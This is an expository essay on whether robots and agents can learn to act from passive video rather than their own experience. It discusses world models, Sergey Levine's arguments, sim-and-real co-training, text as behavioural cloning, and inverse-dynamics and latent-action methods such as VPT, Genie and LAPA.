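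Such errors are common. When Hafner and colleagues asked people to play inside Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model, it tended to add large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. A policy trained there might learn that placing a few blocks is enough to produce a whole structure. Players completed 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4 and 5 in Oasis, but Dreamer 4's memory covers less than ten seconds, and it sometimes changes the items a player is carrying. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) identifies an error built into the usual JEPA method for predicting the next frame. A single frame doesn't show how an object is moving, so a ball in mid-air has the same features whether it is rising or falling. Representing position and motion separately corrected this and improved planning.

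Designers can also limit the damage from prediction errors by keeping the agent close to situations covered by the model's training data. Assran and colleagues restricted each movement to about 13 centimetres, because larger ones were rare in the training data, and had the robot look again after every action so that one bad prediction would not spoil the plan. Hafner and colleagues penalised the policy for departing too far from its cloned version. They also trained the world model's predictions on ordinary play, because training on selected successes would have made those predictions too optimistic. Zholus and colleagues trained their models on longer chains of their own predictions. Before this change, small models often beat larger ones at reaching round an obstacle; afterwards, results improved steadily with computation.

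Dreamer 4's success in the real game shows that these measures can work, since a policy that had mainly learned to exploit the model would have done worse there than the policy it started from. But an agent that must stay near recorded human behaviour loses some of the freedom that made planning attractive, and looking again after each action can't undo a mistake like knocking over the cup. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding small amounts of corrective data from the real environment, where the agent would find out which of its predictions were wrong.

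## The case that acting must be learned mainly by acting

V-JEPA 2 learned first from video and then from a much smaller set of robot recordings. Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, which developed π₀.₅, thinks robots' own experience should be the core of the training. He argued for this in a 2025 essay, *Sporks of AGI*, and that September in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*.

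Levine counts teleoperation as part of a robot's own experience. His company's robots had so far learned by copying people who steered them. He expects trial and error to matter more later, because a robot that starts with no knowledge takes far too long to learn that way. His view of video is closest to the weak claim.

### A year of watching sport

Levine imagines someone who spends a year watching recordings of sport and only then finds out that their job is to play tennis. He thinks this would be a foolish way to prepare. Someone who knew from the start that they would have to play could learn much more from the same recordings, because they would know what to look for.

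One reader of Levine's essay, who watches a lot of Roger Federer and still can't play like a professional, suggested that this is also because the pictures don't show everything going on inside the player. Another reader objected that people can get quite good at tennis through drills before they face strong opponents, so most of their skill comes from a substitute for real matches. But drills still involve hitting real balls with one's own arm, so the example supports learning by acting.

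The example doesn't show how much watching reduces the need for practice. The viewer would surely lose their first match, but they might improve faster than somebody who had never seen the game. The moderate claim requires only that a little practice is enough after a lot of watching.

LeCun's example of the teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours suggests that acting need not be learned mainly by acting. Levine mentions the same teenager to Patel, and notes that nobody would put a five-year-old behind the wheel. Both men think the teenager's earlier years matter, but the teenager spent them both watching and acting, so we can't tell from the example which mattered more.

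### How a goal directs perception

Levine next considers a camera pointed out of a window at clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. A model could get better at predicting this scene by learning how people behave in crowds or how ice particles move in clouds. A great deal of training could go into predicting the clouds without the model ever learning how the pedestrians behave. Language models largely avoided this problem, and *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (Levine, 2025) suggests they did so by copying people's existing understanding of the world.

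LeCun proposes predicting features instead of pixels, but a model that discards the leaves on a tree can still keep features that are useless for the task at hand. Levine proposes training the model on a task. If a robot has to predict the right action for opening a jar, it can reduce its error by tracking the lid but not the clouds. He compares this to psychology experiments in which people concentrating on a task fail to see things right in front of them. Seeing more would be safer in a jungle, so he infers that this narrow focus must be very useful for reaching goals.

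Those experiments show that a goal affects what people notice at the time, but not that people need a goal to learn to see. V-JEPA 2 learned useful features without any goal, although its developers focused its training somewhat by choosing scenes of human action. People who film things also tend to point the camera at what matters, so a camera left running at a window is close to the worst case for learning from video.

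### Whether substitute data stops helping

Levine uses "surrogate data" for anything that stands in for a robot's own experience, such as simulations, recordings from hand-held grippers and videos of people. He argues that it helps only where it overlaps with the robot's situation. For example, a video of a hand unscrewing a lid is useful if the robot's gripper could make a similar movement and the model treats the two cases as alike. A more powerful model is better at distinguishing hands from grippers, so it may learn about each separately, and the overlap shrinks. Engineers could hide the differences by, say, editing the hands out of the video, but Levine compares this to lobotomising the model, because it also removes information the model needs.

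He told Patel that a trainee pilot learns from a flight simulator because the pilot's goal is to fly a real plane. A model trained on a mixture of data is more like someone playing a video game about flying. The game can be of some use, but the player is trying to master it rather than learn to fly.

Experiments with simulated data provide a partial test. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a T-shaped block into position (*Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, 2025). With 10 real demonstrations, the arm succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, and the best mixture with simulated demonstrations raised this to 14. With 50 real demonstrations, the best mixture raised successes from 10 to 19. With 150, the arm succeeded in all 20 trials using real data alone.

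The successful policies learned to distinguish simulation from reality, as Levine would expect. A simple classifier using only a policy's final layer could identify which of the two the policy was in, with 74% to 93% accuracy. The policies still benefited from the simulated data. On the real robot, they behaved mostly as in the real demonstrations, but they seemed to rely on the simulated ones in positions the real ones didn't cover.

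Wei and colleagues also tested what happens when the model can't tell the environments apart by sight. They replaced the real world with a second simulation and made the pictures from both simulations look the same, while the physics still differed. Performance fell slightly, and adding a label that identified the environment restored it. This result supports Levine's warning about hiding differences. When the physics also matched, making the pictures look the same improved performance.

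There was a limit to what simulated data could do. The gains levelled off, and only more demonstrations from the target environment (here, the second simulation) raised the ceiling. The error in the policy's predicted actions roughly followed

error ∝ S^(−0.285) × R^(−0.587)

where S is the number of simulated demonstrations and R the number from the target environment. If a laboratory has 500 of the first and 50 of the second, this formula implies that another 50 from the target environment would be worth about 1,600 more simulated ones.

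Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, explain why substitute data sometimes helps and sometimes does harm. In simplified form, the influence of the real recordings on the policy's choice of action is

w·p_R / (w·p_R + (1 − w)·p_S)

Here w is the weight that training gives to real data, and p_R and p_S measure how well the real and simulated recordings match the current view and a possible action. If the model represents real and simulated views as completely different, p_S is close to zero and the simulated data has no effect. This is the extreme case of Levine's shrinking overlap. If the model represents them as identical, its output varies between the actions suited to each, and it may do worse than without the simulated data. It does best when it represents them as similar but distinguishable.

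Lei and colleagues found this middle state in tasks such as hanging up a mug, with 50 demonstrations from the target environment and about 3,000 simulated ones. It often appeared on its own when the two kinds of data were reasonably balanced. A method that encouraged both similarity and distinguishability raised success rates by about another 20%.

Both dangers Levine describes are real, but a model can detect differences between kinds of data and still use their similarities. Neither group tested whether the overlap shrinks in larger models, which is the part of his argument that matters most for the future. Simulated data is also an easier case than YouTube, because it shows the right kind of robot and includes the actions. Video of real events, however, avoids Levine's objection that a system can't learn anything new about the world from experience it makes up itself.

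### The argument from embodiment

*AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a 2025 essay in The Gradient by Brown University doctoral student Benjamin Spiegel, makes a broader case for interaction. People can play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper but can't sweep a floor that way. Spiegel concludes that many physical problems need an understanding of the world that symbols can't fully express. This objection is stronger against learning from text than against learning from video.

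His criticism of prediction applies to both. A model trained to predict will learn whatever makes prediction easiest, which may be a collection of shortcuts. One model trained on Othello moves learned rules such as "if B4 has not been played before A4, then B4 is empty", which don't hold in every game. A video model might likewise learn that lids come off after hands twist them, without learning that a stuck lid needs more force.

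Spiegel also argues that scaling worked for text and images because people had already produced huge amounts of both, while scaling to general intelligence would require "forms of embodiment data that we simply don't have". He would rather build agents that learn by interacting and that use one system for all perception and another for all action, from writing to handling objects.

Spiegel wrote that combining separately trained language, vision and action models was "sure to fail in the near term" to produce human-level general intelligence, including motion planning. Progress since then makes such confidence harder to justify. Jang (2026) reports in *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic that weren't built specifically to control robots, are starting to do robot tasks quite competently. This suggests that a model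 can learn much of what a robot needs before it has a body, but not that it learns this from video.

### The human body as one more embodiment

Another reader of Levine's essay replied that the human body is just another embodiment, with data that is plentiful and easy to get, and that a robot hand with fingers is closer to a human hand than to a simple gripper. For humanoid robots, then, video of people may be a better substitute than recordings from other robots.

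Levine's own work lends this reply some support. In *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, he told Heater (2026) about a project that asked 33 other laboratories for their robot data. A model trained on all of it had success rates averaging 50% higher than those of the systems that individual laboratories had developed for their own robots. Physical Intelligence's models also work without a special description of each robot. They receive camera pictures, infer from them which body they are controlling, and output a list of about 38 numbers, with zeros for any that the robot doesn't use.

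If one model can learn from so many bodies, it may also learn from human ones. But researchers would first have to estimate the person's movements from the video, then test whether those movements are useful to a robot.

### Order and proportion

Another reader called the essay a tautology, saying that data from the task itself is obviously the best to train on and that the important question is how much of it a robot needs. Levine replied that many readers had thought the answer obvious, but about half of them thought he was obviously right and the other half thought he was obviously wrong.

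He conceded to Patel that a model which already controls robots may learn better from other data, because it knows what it is trying to do. He said that adding web data to robot training already helps robots cope with new situations, and he suspects that other difficult sources will become easier to use. In May 2026 he told Heater that simulation and video would be more useful "on top of" models trained on a lot of real-world data. He said people can learn from a cartoon because they already know roughly how the world works.

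Levine expects stronger models to get more out of substitute data here, which is in some tension with the shrinking-overlap argument that they should get less. Both can be true if the benefit depends on what the model has already learned. A strong model with no experience of acting might not connect video to anything the robot does, while one that had already acted could.

The dispute is then partly about order, since V-JEPA 2 was trained on video first and Levine would have a robot act first. There is little evidence yet on which order works better. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, training on simulated and real data together worked better than training on simulated data and then real data, but they didn't try real data first. Physical Intelligence's own models are built on Gemma, a Google model already trained on text and pictures, with an added part that outputs actions. So Levine accepts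 that learning from passive data can come first, but doubts whether video can be that data.

Jang used to think that household robots would need millions of hours of teleoperation in customers' homes. He now thinks a model can get most of its general ability from other data and learn to control a particular robot from a small amount of that robot's own data. He gives these rough quantities for the data robotics companies use in 2026.

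| Kind of data | Rough amount |
|---|---|
| Egocentric video | Millions of hours |
| People using hand-held grippers | Hundreds of thousands of hours |
| Teleoperated robots | Tens of thousands of hours |
| High-quality demonstrations on the particular robot | A few hours |

These proportions fit the moderate claim, but the hours don't show how much each kind of data contributes. Even the amount of teleoperation data is large by past standards. Much egocentric video is commissioned, so the list is weak evidence about internet video in the strict sense. Jang thinks companies may start pretraining on more ordinary video if the trend continues.

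Levine thinks researchers exaggerate the cost of real data. He compares collecting it to building a house or a bridge, and says that with a million robots at work the problem would be deciding what to throw away. Patel objected that language models gained abilities nobody had planned because the internet happened to contain the right text, whereas people collect robot data for particular tasks. Levine answered that models can combine what they have learned in new ways. For example, one of his robots accidentally picked up two T-shirts while folding laundry and put the second back in the bin, which the researchers hadn't expected. But without knowing what its training data contained, we can't be sure how new this behaviour was.

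Physical Intelligence also tried a list of household tasks, including washing a frying pan and making a peanut butter sandwich, that a former colleague of some of its staff had published as a challenge. Levine says its existing model could do almost all of them after a little extra data collection. That is good evidence that a model with plenty of robot experience can learn new tasks from little additional data, but it doesn't show that video couldn't have replaced much of that experience.

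The right proportion may also depend on the skill. In a recent kitchen test, one of the company's robots dropped a clean plate on the floor, picked it up and put it away without washing it again. Levine told Heater that such lapses of common sense are now a bigger problem than basic movements, and resemble the problems faced by language models. So even on his account, a robot may need to learn how to grip a plate mainly by acting, but could learn from other data that a plate from the floor needs washing.

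## Whether text records actions in a way that video does not

Even Levine builds on models pretrained on passive text and pictures, and it isn't obvious why passive text should be more useful than passive video. One explanation is that a text consists of its writer's actions, while a video consists of observations.

### Predicting words and producing them

A person who writes "the lid is stuck" performs an action with each word, and a language model also acts by producing words. When pretraining raises the probability of "stuck" after "the lid is", the model gets better at predicting the text and also becomes more likely to write the same thing. The prediction doesn't have to be converted into an action, because the software that runs the model picks a token according to the predicted probabilities and adds it to the text. Pretraining on text is therefore behavioural cloning (learning to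 imitate recorded actions) in which the text itself supplies the action labels.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, writes in *Foom & Doom 2* that pretraining "magically transmutes observations into behavior". He calls this magical because nothing like it happens in people. Someone who watches a friend open a jar may learn to predict how the lid will turn and sound. But to open a jar themselves, they have to send commands to their own arm muscles, and there is no straightforward way to translate what they saw and heard into those commands. Byrnes thinks people imitate each other because they want to, whereas a pretrained language model imitates without any such desire.

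He uses the same idea to explain why people say that language models "hallucinate" when they make up book titles. A pretrained model's output is close to a sample of its predicted observations, so a word for false perception fits quite well. Critics prefer "confabulate", which describes a person inventing things without realising it.

Byrnes attributes about 99% of the competence of current language models to this kind of imitation, though he accepts that this estimate may stop being true as reinforcement learning grows. In an example with invented numbers, a model has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a correct proof of something difficult before any training, a 0.1% chance after pretraining and a 30% chance after post-training. Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷ and post-training multiplies it by 300. That factor of 300 still turns a model that almost always fails into a useful one. But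 reinforcement learning could hardly have started from 10⁻⁵⁰, because the model would never have produced a success to learn from. Pretraining on video would likewise need to make an agent succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

Some text doesn't record a writer's choices. Byrnes mentions data dumps, and a file of hourly temperatures is one example. The next number depends on the weather, so a model that predicts it well has learned something about the weather but very little about how people behave.

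### Policy and dynamics in a video

As with the world models described earlier, a video model's prediction is an average over the possible actions:

p(next frame | past) = Σ p(next frame | past, action) × p(action | past)

The last factor is the person's policy, and the one before it describes the dynamics, meaning how the world responds to each action.

For text, the sum becomes very simple. Writing the word "stuck" always puts "stuck" on the page, so the dynamics factor is 1 for that word and 0 for every other word. Only one term is left:

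p(next token | past) = p(action | past)

A model that predicts text well has therefore learned the writer's policy, while a model that predicts video well has learned only the combined effect of policy and dynamics. Many combinations of the two can produce the same effect.

Suppose a collection of clips shows a cup on a tabletop, with the person's hands always out of sight. The cup moves in half of the clips. The table lists three explanations that fit this footage equally well.

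| Explanation | How often people push | Cup moves after a push | Cup moves without a push | Clips in which the cup moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing always works | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Pushing works half the time | 100% | 50% | No such clips | 50% |
| Pushing makes no difference | Any share | 50% | 50% | 50% |

What an agent should do to move the cup depends on which explanation is right. If pushing always works, it should push once. If pushing works half the time, it should expect to try again or find another method. If pushing makes no difference, it shouldn't push. An agent meant only to copy people has a similar problem, because it can't tell whether they push always, half the time or never. Another million clips would confirm that the cup moves half the time, but they wouldn't show which explanation is right.

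In *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, Schur (2026) proves that if footage comes from a single policy and the actions are hidden, different combinations of actions and effects can produce exactly the same observations. Schur's example is a video of a television that keeps changing channel. The television may be broken, or somebody off camera may be using the remote.

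Schur also shows a way around the problem by comparing people who behave differently. Suppose each clip of the cup is labelled with the person in it, and one person always pushes while another never does. If pushing always works, the first person's cup moves in every clip. If pushing works half the time, it moves in half of them. If pushing makes no difference, the two people's cups move equally often. Schur proves that when people's habits differ enough, a learner can recover both their policies and the effects of their actions. This would not identify which of the recovered actions was a push, but a few examples labelled with their actions would be enough to do so.

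His proof assumes that a person's identity affects the result only through the action they choose. But people on YouTube also differ in their strength, cups and tables. If one person's cup moves more often, they may push it more often or have a smoother table. The differences between people in internet video are therefore useful evidence, but they don't satisfy the conditions of the proof.

### How much of the action is visible

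The cup example is unusually hard because the push is invisible. Most footage of people at work shows their hands, so a model can compare frames where fingers press against a cup with frames where they don't, and learn that a cup usually slides when somebody pushes it. Researchers have been developing ways to infer hidden actions since at least 2018, when *Learning what you can do before doing anything* separated an agent's actions from the state of its surroundings. More recently, *ViPRA* (2025) learns latent actions from videos of both people and robots, and *One Prior, Two Dynamics* (2026) adapts a pretrained video model to the task.

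Even when a video shows a person's hands, it doesn't directly show how hard the fingers press or what the person is trying to do. A still frame shows even less. Byrnes cites an example by the researchers Owain Evans and Jacob Steinhardt, who present a frame from a film and ask what actions it shows. A picture of a man holding a door handle, for instance, could show him opening the door or closing it.

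Screen recordings are more like text, but some actions leave no immediate trace on the screen. When somebody copies a paragraph with a keyboard shortcut, the screen may show no sign of it until they paste. Schur's analysis covers this case too. If two actions lead to the same next observation, a model can't tell them apart at that point in the footage. It would have to look further ahead in the recording to learn that the person had copied something.

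Text also leaves out many actions. A recipe that says "knead for ten minutes" records what its writer typed, but not the movements of kneading. It also omits any loaves the writer ruined and any drafts they deleted. For physical work, text records fewer of the actions than video does. Its advantage is limited to agents that act by writing, though such agents can now do a lot, including writing computer programs and sending commands to other software.

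Even when the task is writing, the text usually omits the thoughts behind it. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat web text as the compressed result of a much longer thought process. In their model, a text X depends on hidden thoughts Z:

p(X) = Σ p(X | Z) × p(Z)

This has the same form as the sum for video, with thoughts in place of actions. To test how much the missing thoughts matter, the researchers further trained a small pretrained language model on a limited collection of mathematical web pages. In one version, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini inserted the background knowledge and reasoning that the writers had probably left out. The table shows the results on MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving.

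| Further training | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| Original web pages | 5.7% |
| Pages rewritten in a step-by-step style | 19.4% |
| Pages with inferred thoughts added | 25.4% |

Some of the improvement may have come from GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge, since rewriting the pages also helped a lot. But the inferred thoughts helped more. In another experiment, a small model learned to infer the thoughts itself and kept improving over at least three rounds.

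Text also has a hidden-variable problem, because it often omits the writer's thoughts, but the consequences are less serious. A language model can produce the writer's words, which are the actions it needs, without learning the thoughts behind them, whereas a video model that never learns the hidden actions can only produce more video. The gaps in text are also easier to fill, because some people write out their reasoning and a language model can learn from them. There is no comparable supply of videos with a record of the commands that people sent to their muscles.

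### Text has already been filtered

Levine's example of a camera pointed out of a window suggests another difference between text and video. People who write about a scene choose what to mention, so text already describes the scene in terms of the things people care about. Someone writing about the street outside the window might say that a cyclist nearly hit a child, but would be very unlikely to describe the ice particles in the clouds.

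A language model can copy these choices, but a video model has to find useful features for itself. Levine thinks this is why video prediction hasn't yet been as successful as text prediction, although the idea of getting intelligence from video is older.

Hidden actions and irrelevant detail usually occur together in video, so it is hard to tell which slows learning more. Speech helps separate them. A recording of someone talking captures their actions, and a speech model acts by producing sound, so predicting speech and imitating it are the same task, as they are for text. But the recording also contains irrelevant detail, such as the speaker's voice, their mood and background noise. If hidden actions were the only obstacle, a model should learn language from speech about as easily as from text.

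Speech models in fact learn language much more slowly. Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, trained more than 50 models on speech alone and compared them with text models of various sizes. They found that a score Q on a language test grew with the computation C used in training, roughly as

Q ∝ C^γ

until it began to level off. On a test of grammar, γ was 0.066 for text and 0.021 for speech. This means that an improvement which takes 10 times as much computation with text takes about 1,400 times as much with speech. On a test where the model had to choose the sensible ending to a short story, it takes about 500 times as much.

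*Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues at Apple, 2026) suggests that these figures may be too high, because Cuervo and Marxer used the same training settings for every amount of computation, which tends to make large models look worse than they are. But Apple's results still show a large gap. A second of conversation corresponds to about four text tokens, while Apple's model represented it as 80 short slices of sound. Their 16-billion-parameter model, trained on tens of millions of hours of conversation, produced expressive speech in several languages and voices but still had trouble staying coherent for long. Ramapuram and colleagues conclude that making such models bigger is impractical with current data and computers, unless researchers find a better method or add text. Earlier work described in *Scaling Open Discrete Audio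 Foundation Models* (2026) found that mixing in text does speed up learning.

These results support Levine's argument that unfiltered detail slows learning even when the recording includes the actions. They aren't a perfect test, because speech and text also differ in content. Ramapuram and colleagues mention the lack of a spoken equivalent of Wikipedia as one reason speech models know less. Still, video contains far more detail per second than sound does, so even with perfect labels for the actions in every YouTube video, a model would probably need much more data and computation to learn from them than a language model needs to learn from text.

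### One model trained on text and video

Patel told Levine that, according to a Google DeepMind researcher, training a language model on pictures and video doesn't seem to make it much better at text tasks. The researcher's explanation was that a model represents text by its meaning but represents pictures and video as little more than compressed pixels, so what it learns from one is of little use for the other.

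In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Tong, Fan, LeCun and colleagues at Meta and New York University tested how text and video data affect each other. They trained models from scratch, so that no ability could come from an earlier language model. The models learned text by predicting the next token, and video by removing noise from the features of each frame, given the frames before it.

Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and 520 billion tokens of video without captions, and another on the same amount of text alone. The model trained with video was slightly better at predicting ordinary web text and slightly worse at predicting a collection of notes that differed more from its training data. Adding video therefore had little effect on language performance. Adding pictures with captions did more harm, which the researchers attribute to the unusual style of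 captions.

Text helped the model with vision more than visual data helped it with text. Adding text while keeping the amount of visual data the same made the model better at generating pictures, partly because it generated them from written descriptions, so understanding the words better was bound to help. Video helped the model answer questions about pictures. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion tokens of video did better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of questions alone. So did a model trained with ordinary text in place of the video.

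The experiment closest to acting tested navigation. The model received four frames from a moving robot's camera and a movement written out as numbers, and had to predict the next view. It then planned routes to a pictured destination with the same kind of search as V-JEPA 2-AC, trying 120 possible sequences of movements at a time. Adding 50 billion tokens of ordinary video to 50 billion tokens of navigation data improved the routes more than adding another 50 billion tokens of navigation data did. Video also helped more than text or captioned pictures. In a further test with 200 billion training tokens in total, the model planned about as well with 1% navigation data as with a larger share.

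This is good evidence for the moderate claim, at least for navigation. The model learned most of what it needed to know about how scenes change from the general data, and learned what the robot's movements did from a small share of data with actions. But navigation is an easy case for video, because the action is the movement of the camera, which the footage shows. The force of a hand on a cup is much harder to see. Tong and colleagues also used only one frame per second of ordinary video, which is enough to follow someone walking through a building but would miss most of what happens when a person picks something up.

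Text also helped with the filtering in most of the experiments, because an existing encoder, SigLIP 2, turned each frame into features it had learned from pictures paired with text. Those features were therefore already shaped by what people choose to write about, which is the advantage that Levine says raw video lacks. A model trained on raw pixels instead was clearly worse at generating pictures, and worse by a smaller margin at answering questions about them.

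Tong and colleagues then measured how best to divide computation between model size and data, for language and for vision. For language, the best amount of data grew with computation C as C^0.53, so model size and data should grow at nearly the same rate. For vision it grew as C^0.63, so more of any extra computation should go to data. Larger models would therefore need more visual data relative to text, 14 times as much with 100 billion parameters as with 1 billion, and 51 times as much with a trillion. The best model size also grew at different rates for language and vision, and using a network that activates only some of its parameters for each token halved that difference.

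We would expect these figures if visual data contained a lot of detail that a model must learn to ignore, but they don't prove that this is the cause. Tong and colleagues measured the visual error on still pictures, so the figures for video could differ. They estimate that training vision properly at a trillion parameters would take more data and computation than developers currently use to pretrain language models. The internet probably has that much video, but processing it all would be expensive.

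## Whether missing actions, forces and intentions can be recovered from video

Even with enough computing power to learn from all the video on the internet, a model would have to infer people's actions, the forces they use and what they are trying to do. What a robot can learn from a video of a woman opening a jar depends partly on how well a model can infer these things.

### Why past actions are easier to infer than future ones

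Suppose a player in Minecraft is standing in front of a tree. They might chop it down, walk round it or open their inventory, and a policy that imitates people has to learn how likely each of these is. But if the next frame shows the tree slightly further to the left, the player almost certainly turned right. An inverse dynamics model can use that next frame. For a clip with observations o₁ to o_T, it estimates

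p(a_t | o₁, …, o_T)

where a_t is the action at moment t. Behavioural cloning has to estimate

p(a_t | o₁, …, o_t)

which uses only what the player had seen by then. The inverse dynamics model mainly has to learn how the game responds to the keys and mouse, which is much simpler than learning everything that people might decide to do. When Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, compared the two on the same recordings, the inverse dynamics model needed roughly a hundredth of the data.

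### OpenAI's recipe for Minecraft

Baker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, first paid contractors to play Minecraft while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. Their best inverse dynamics model learned from 1,962 hours of these recordings. On recordings not used in training, it correctly identified 90.6% of key presses and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movements.

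The researchers then found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos on the web. Many had logos or the player's face over the picture, or showed other versions of the game, so they trained a filter on 8,800 labelled images and kept about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labelled this footage with actions. Finally, they trained a policy with half a billion parameters to predict those actions from the earlier frames alone.

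The resulting policy could chop down trees, swim, hunt animals and make simple items. It was still far worse than the contractors, who made an average of 5.44 crafting tables in an hour, compared with 0.19 for the policy. The table shows what further training added.

| Further training | Result |
|---|---|
| Web videos of the start of a game | 2.5 times as many crafting tables, but no new skills |
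| Contractors building a basic house | 213 times as many crafting tables, plus wooden and stone tools |
| Web videos of the start of a game, then reinforcement learning | A diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games |

After reinforcement learning, the policy made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games and found diamonds in almost 20%. Human players with the same goal did so in 57% and 15% of games, but they made a diamond pickaxe more often than the policy, in 12% of games.

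Reinforcement learning without the video pretraining achieved almost nothing. To get a single log, a player must hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive actions, and a policy that attacks at random half the time has about one chance in 10¹⁸ of doing so. This is a real case of the problem in Byrnes's invented example, where a model that never succeeds has no successes to learn from. Even with the pretraining, learning to make a diamond pickaxe took about 1.3 million practice games, or over 200,000 hours of play, roughly three times as much as the web video.

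In a smaller test, training the inverse dynamics model on more than 100 hours of labelled recordings improved the policies little. The amount of web video mattered more. Policies began to make crafting tables only with over 5,000 hours of it, and they made stone tools only after training on the full 70,000 hours and then on the house-building recordings. This is good evidence for the moderate claim in Minecraft, at least for the simpler skills.

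Standard Intelligence later used much the same method for computer screens. The method suits games and computers because a key press has the same effect whoever makes it, and contractors can record their key presses. Robot commands don't produce a human hand's movements, so there are no such commands to record.

### How latent actions work

Latent actions are a model's own codes for unrecorded actions. Learning to act with them usually takes four steps, of which only the last needs real actions:

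1. An encoder receives a frame o and a later frame o′, and produces a code z for the change between them.
2. A bottleneck limits how much the code can hold, often by making the encoder choose from a short list. Without one, the encoder might simply copy the later frame into the code.
3. A decoder receives o and z and tries to reconstruct o′. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to reduce the error ‖o′ − ô′‖², where ô′ is the reconstruction.
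4. A policy learns to predict the codes from what the camera shows. A small set of recordings with real actions then teaches it, or a separate converter, to produce real commands.

*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) used the first three steps to turn video into a playable world. The Google DeepMind model learned from 30,000 hours of internet footage of two-dimensional platform games and used only eight codes. A user supplied a starting picture and chose a code, and the model generated the next frame. Users had to find out what each code did, as they would with the buttons on an unfamiliar controller, but each code kept the same meaning across scenes.

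Bruce and colleagues also used the codes to train an agent. The encoder assigned codes to videos of an expert playing CoinRun, a game that was almost certainly not in the training data, and a policy learned to predict those codes. With 200 samples of the expert's real actions to match codes to controls, the policy solved as many levels as one trained entirely on real actions. Genie ran at about one frame per second. According to *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026), its successor Genie 3 generates 24 frames per second in three-dimensional scenes.

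*Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (Ye, Jang and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to robots and called the resulting models LAPA. Each change received four codes, each from a list of eight, which allows 4,096 combinations. A model that could already process pictures and text learned to predict these codes from a picture and an instruction. The researchers then replaced its output layer and trained it on 150 robot demonstrations for each of three tasks: putting an object in a sink, covering it with a towel and knocking it over. The table gives average scores, including credit for partial success.

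| Pretraining data | Actions used in pretraining? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No robot or human video | No | 21.2% |
| 220,000 clips of people handling objects | No | 34.0% |
| Bridge, recordings from one type of robot | No | 36.8% |
| Bridge, same starting model | Yes | 32.6% |
| Open X-Embodiment, recordings from many robots | No | 50.1% |
| Open X-Embodiment, a different model (OpenVLA) | Yes | 43.9% |

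The human clips clearly helped, although the hands in them looked nothing like the robot's gripper. With only 54 trials per model, the differences of a few points between the Bridge rows and the human-video row could be chance. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model trained on one robot's real commands has more trouble adapting to another robot, while codes describe movement more generally. The same code did produce similar movements in pictures of different robots.

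Codes also worked better than an inverse dynamics model when the surroundings changed. In one test, the video showed real robots but the labelled actions came from a simulation. On familiar kinds of task, LAPA succeeded 33.6% of the time, compared with 18% for a policy trained on labels from an inverse dynamics model and 15.6% for one without any such pretraining. A policy pretrained on the real actions reached 64.8%, so the codes gave only part of the benefit of those actions.

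The last step, replacing the layer that predicts codes, can also lose information. *From Video to Control* (2026) points out that this may leave a gap between what the model learned and the commands it must produce. *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) instead describes a system that keeps the codes and feeds them directly into the part that outputs robot actions.

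### When something else is moving

Nothing in this method tells the encoder whose movement to describe. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, studied a simplified version in which the next observation is

o′ = o + q + ε

Here q is the change the agent causes and ε is every other change, including what other people do. They proved that, if both kinds of change are unrelated to the current observation, training is equivalent to applying principal component analysis, a statistical method that keeps the directions in which data vary most, to q + ε. If nothing else changes and the code is large enough, the code captures the action. Otherwise it captures whatever varies most.

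For example, suppose a hand changes 1,000 pixels of a picture while a cyclist outside the window changes 5,000 by similar amounts. If the code has room for only one of them, training will lead it to describe the cyclist, because that removes five-sixths of the error, while describing the hand removes one-sixth.

Zhang and colleagues also found that predictable behaviour makes actions harder to learn. If people always twist a lid as soon as they touch it, the decoder can predict the twist from the first frame, so the code doesn't need to include it. Footage of people behaving more randomly is better for learning actions, but skilled workers tend to do things the same way each time.

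Camera movement causes similar trouble. Ye and colleagues found that some of the codes learned from human clips represented changes of viewpoint. These codes may be useful for a robot that walks, but a robot arm on a table can't perform a head turn. The problem is worse in egocentric video, because the wearer's head moves constantly and often turns towards whatever the hand is about to touch.

*Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much visual distractions harm this kind of learning. The experiments used four simulated bodies, including a running cheetah and a walking humanoid, and added background videos, camera shake and changes to the bodies' colours. With these distractions, the standard method did worse than ignoring the unlabelled video and cloning the few recordings that had actions. An improved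 version made the real actions eight times easier to read from the codes it learned, but the resulting policies were only slightly better than cloning.

Part of that improvement came from increasing each code from 128 numbers to 8,192. A large code can hold the action, but it also describes the background, and the policy must then learn to predict both. A small code is easier to predict but may leave out the action. Nikulin and colleagues addressed this by using real actions while the model was learning its codes, rather than only in the last step. With actions for 2.5% of the data, the policies reached 44% of the performance of policies cloned from fully labelled data.

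Another of their results is less encouraging for learning from human video. When the model learned its codes from three of the bodies and was then used to control the fourth, it did no better than a model trained from scratch to imitate the fourth body's few labelled recordings. Ye and colleagues' robot did benefit from human video, so imperfect codes can help, but they don't always.

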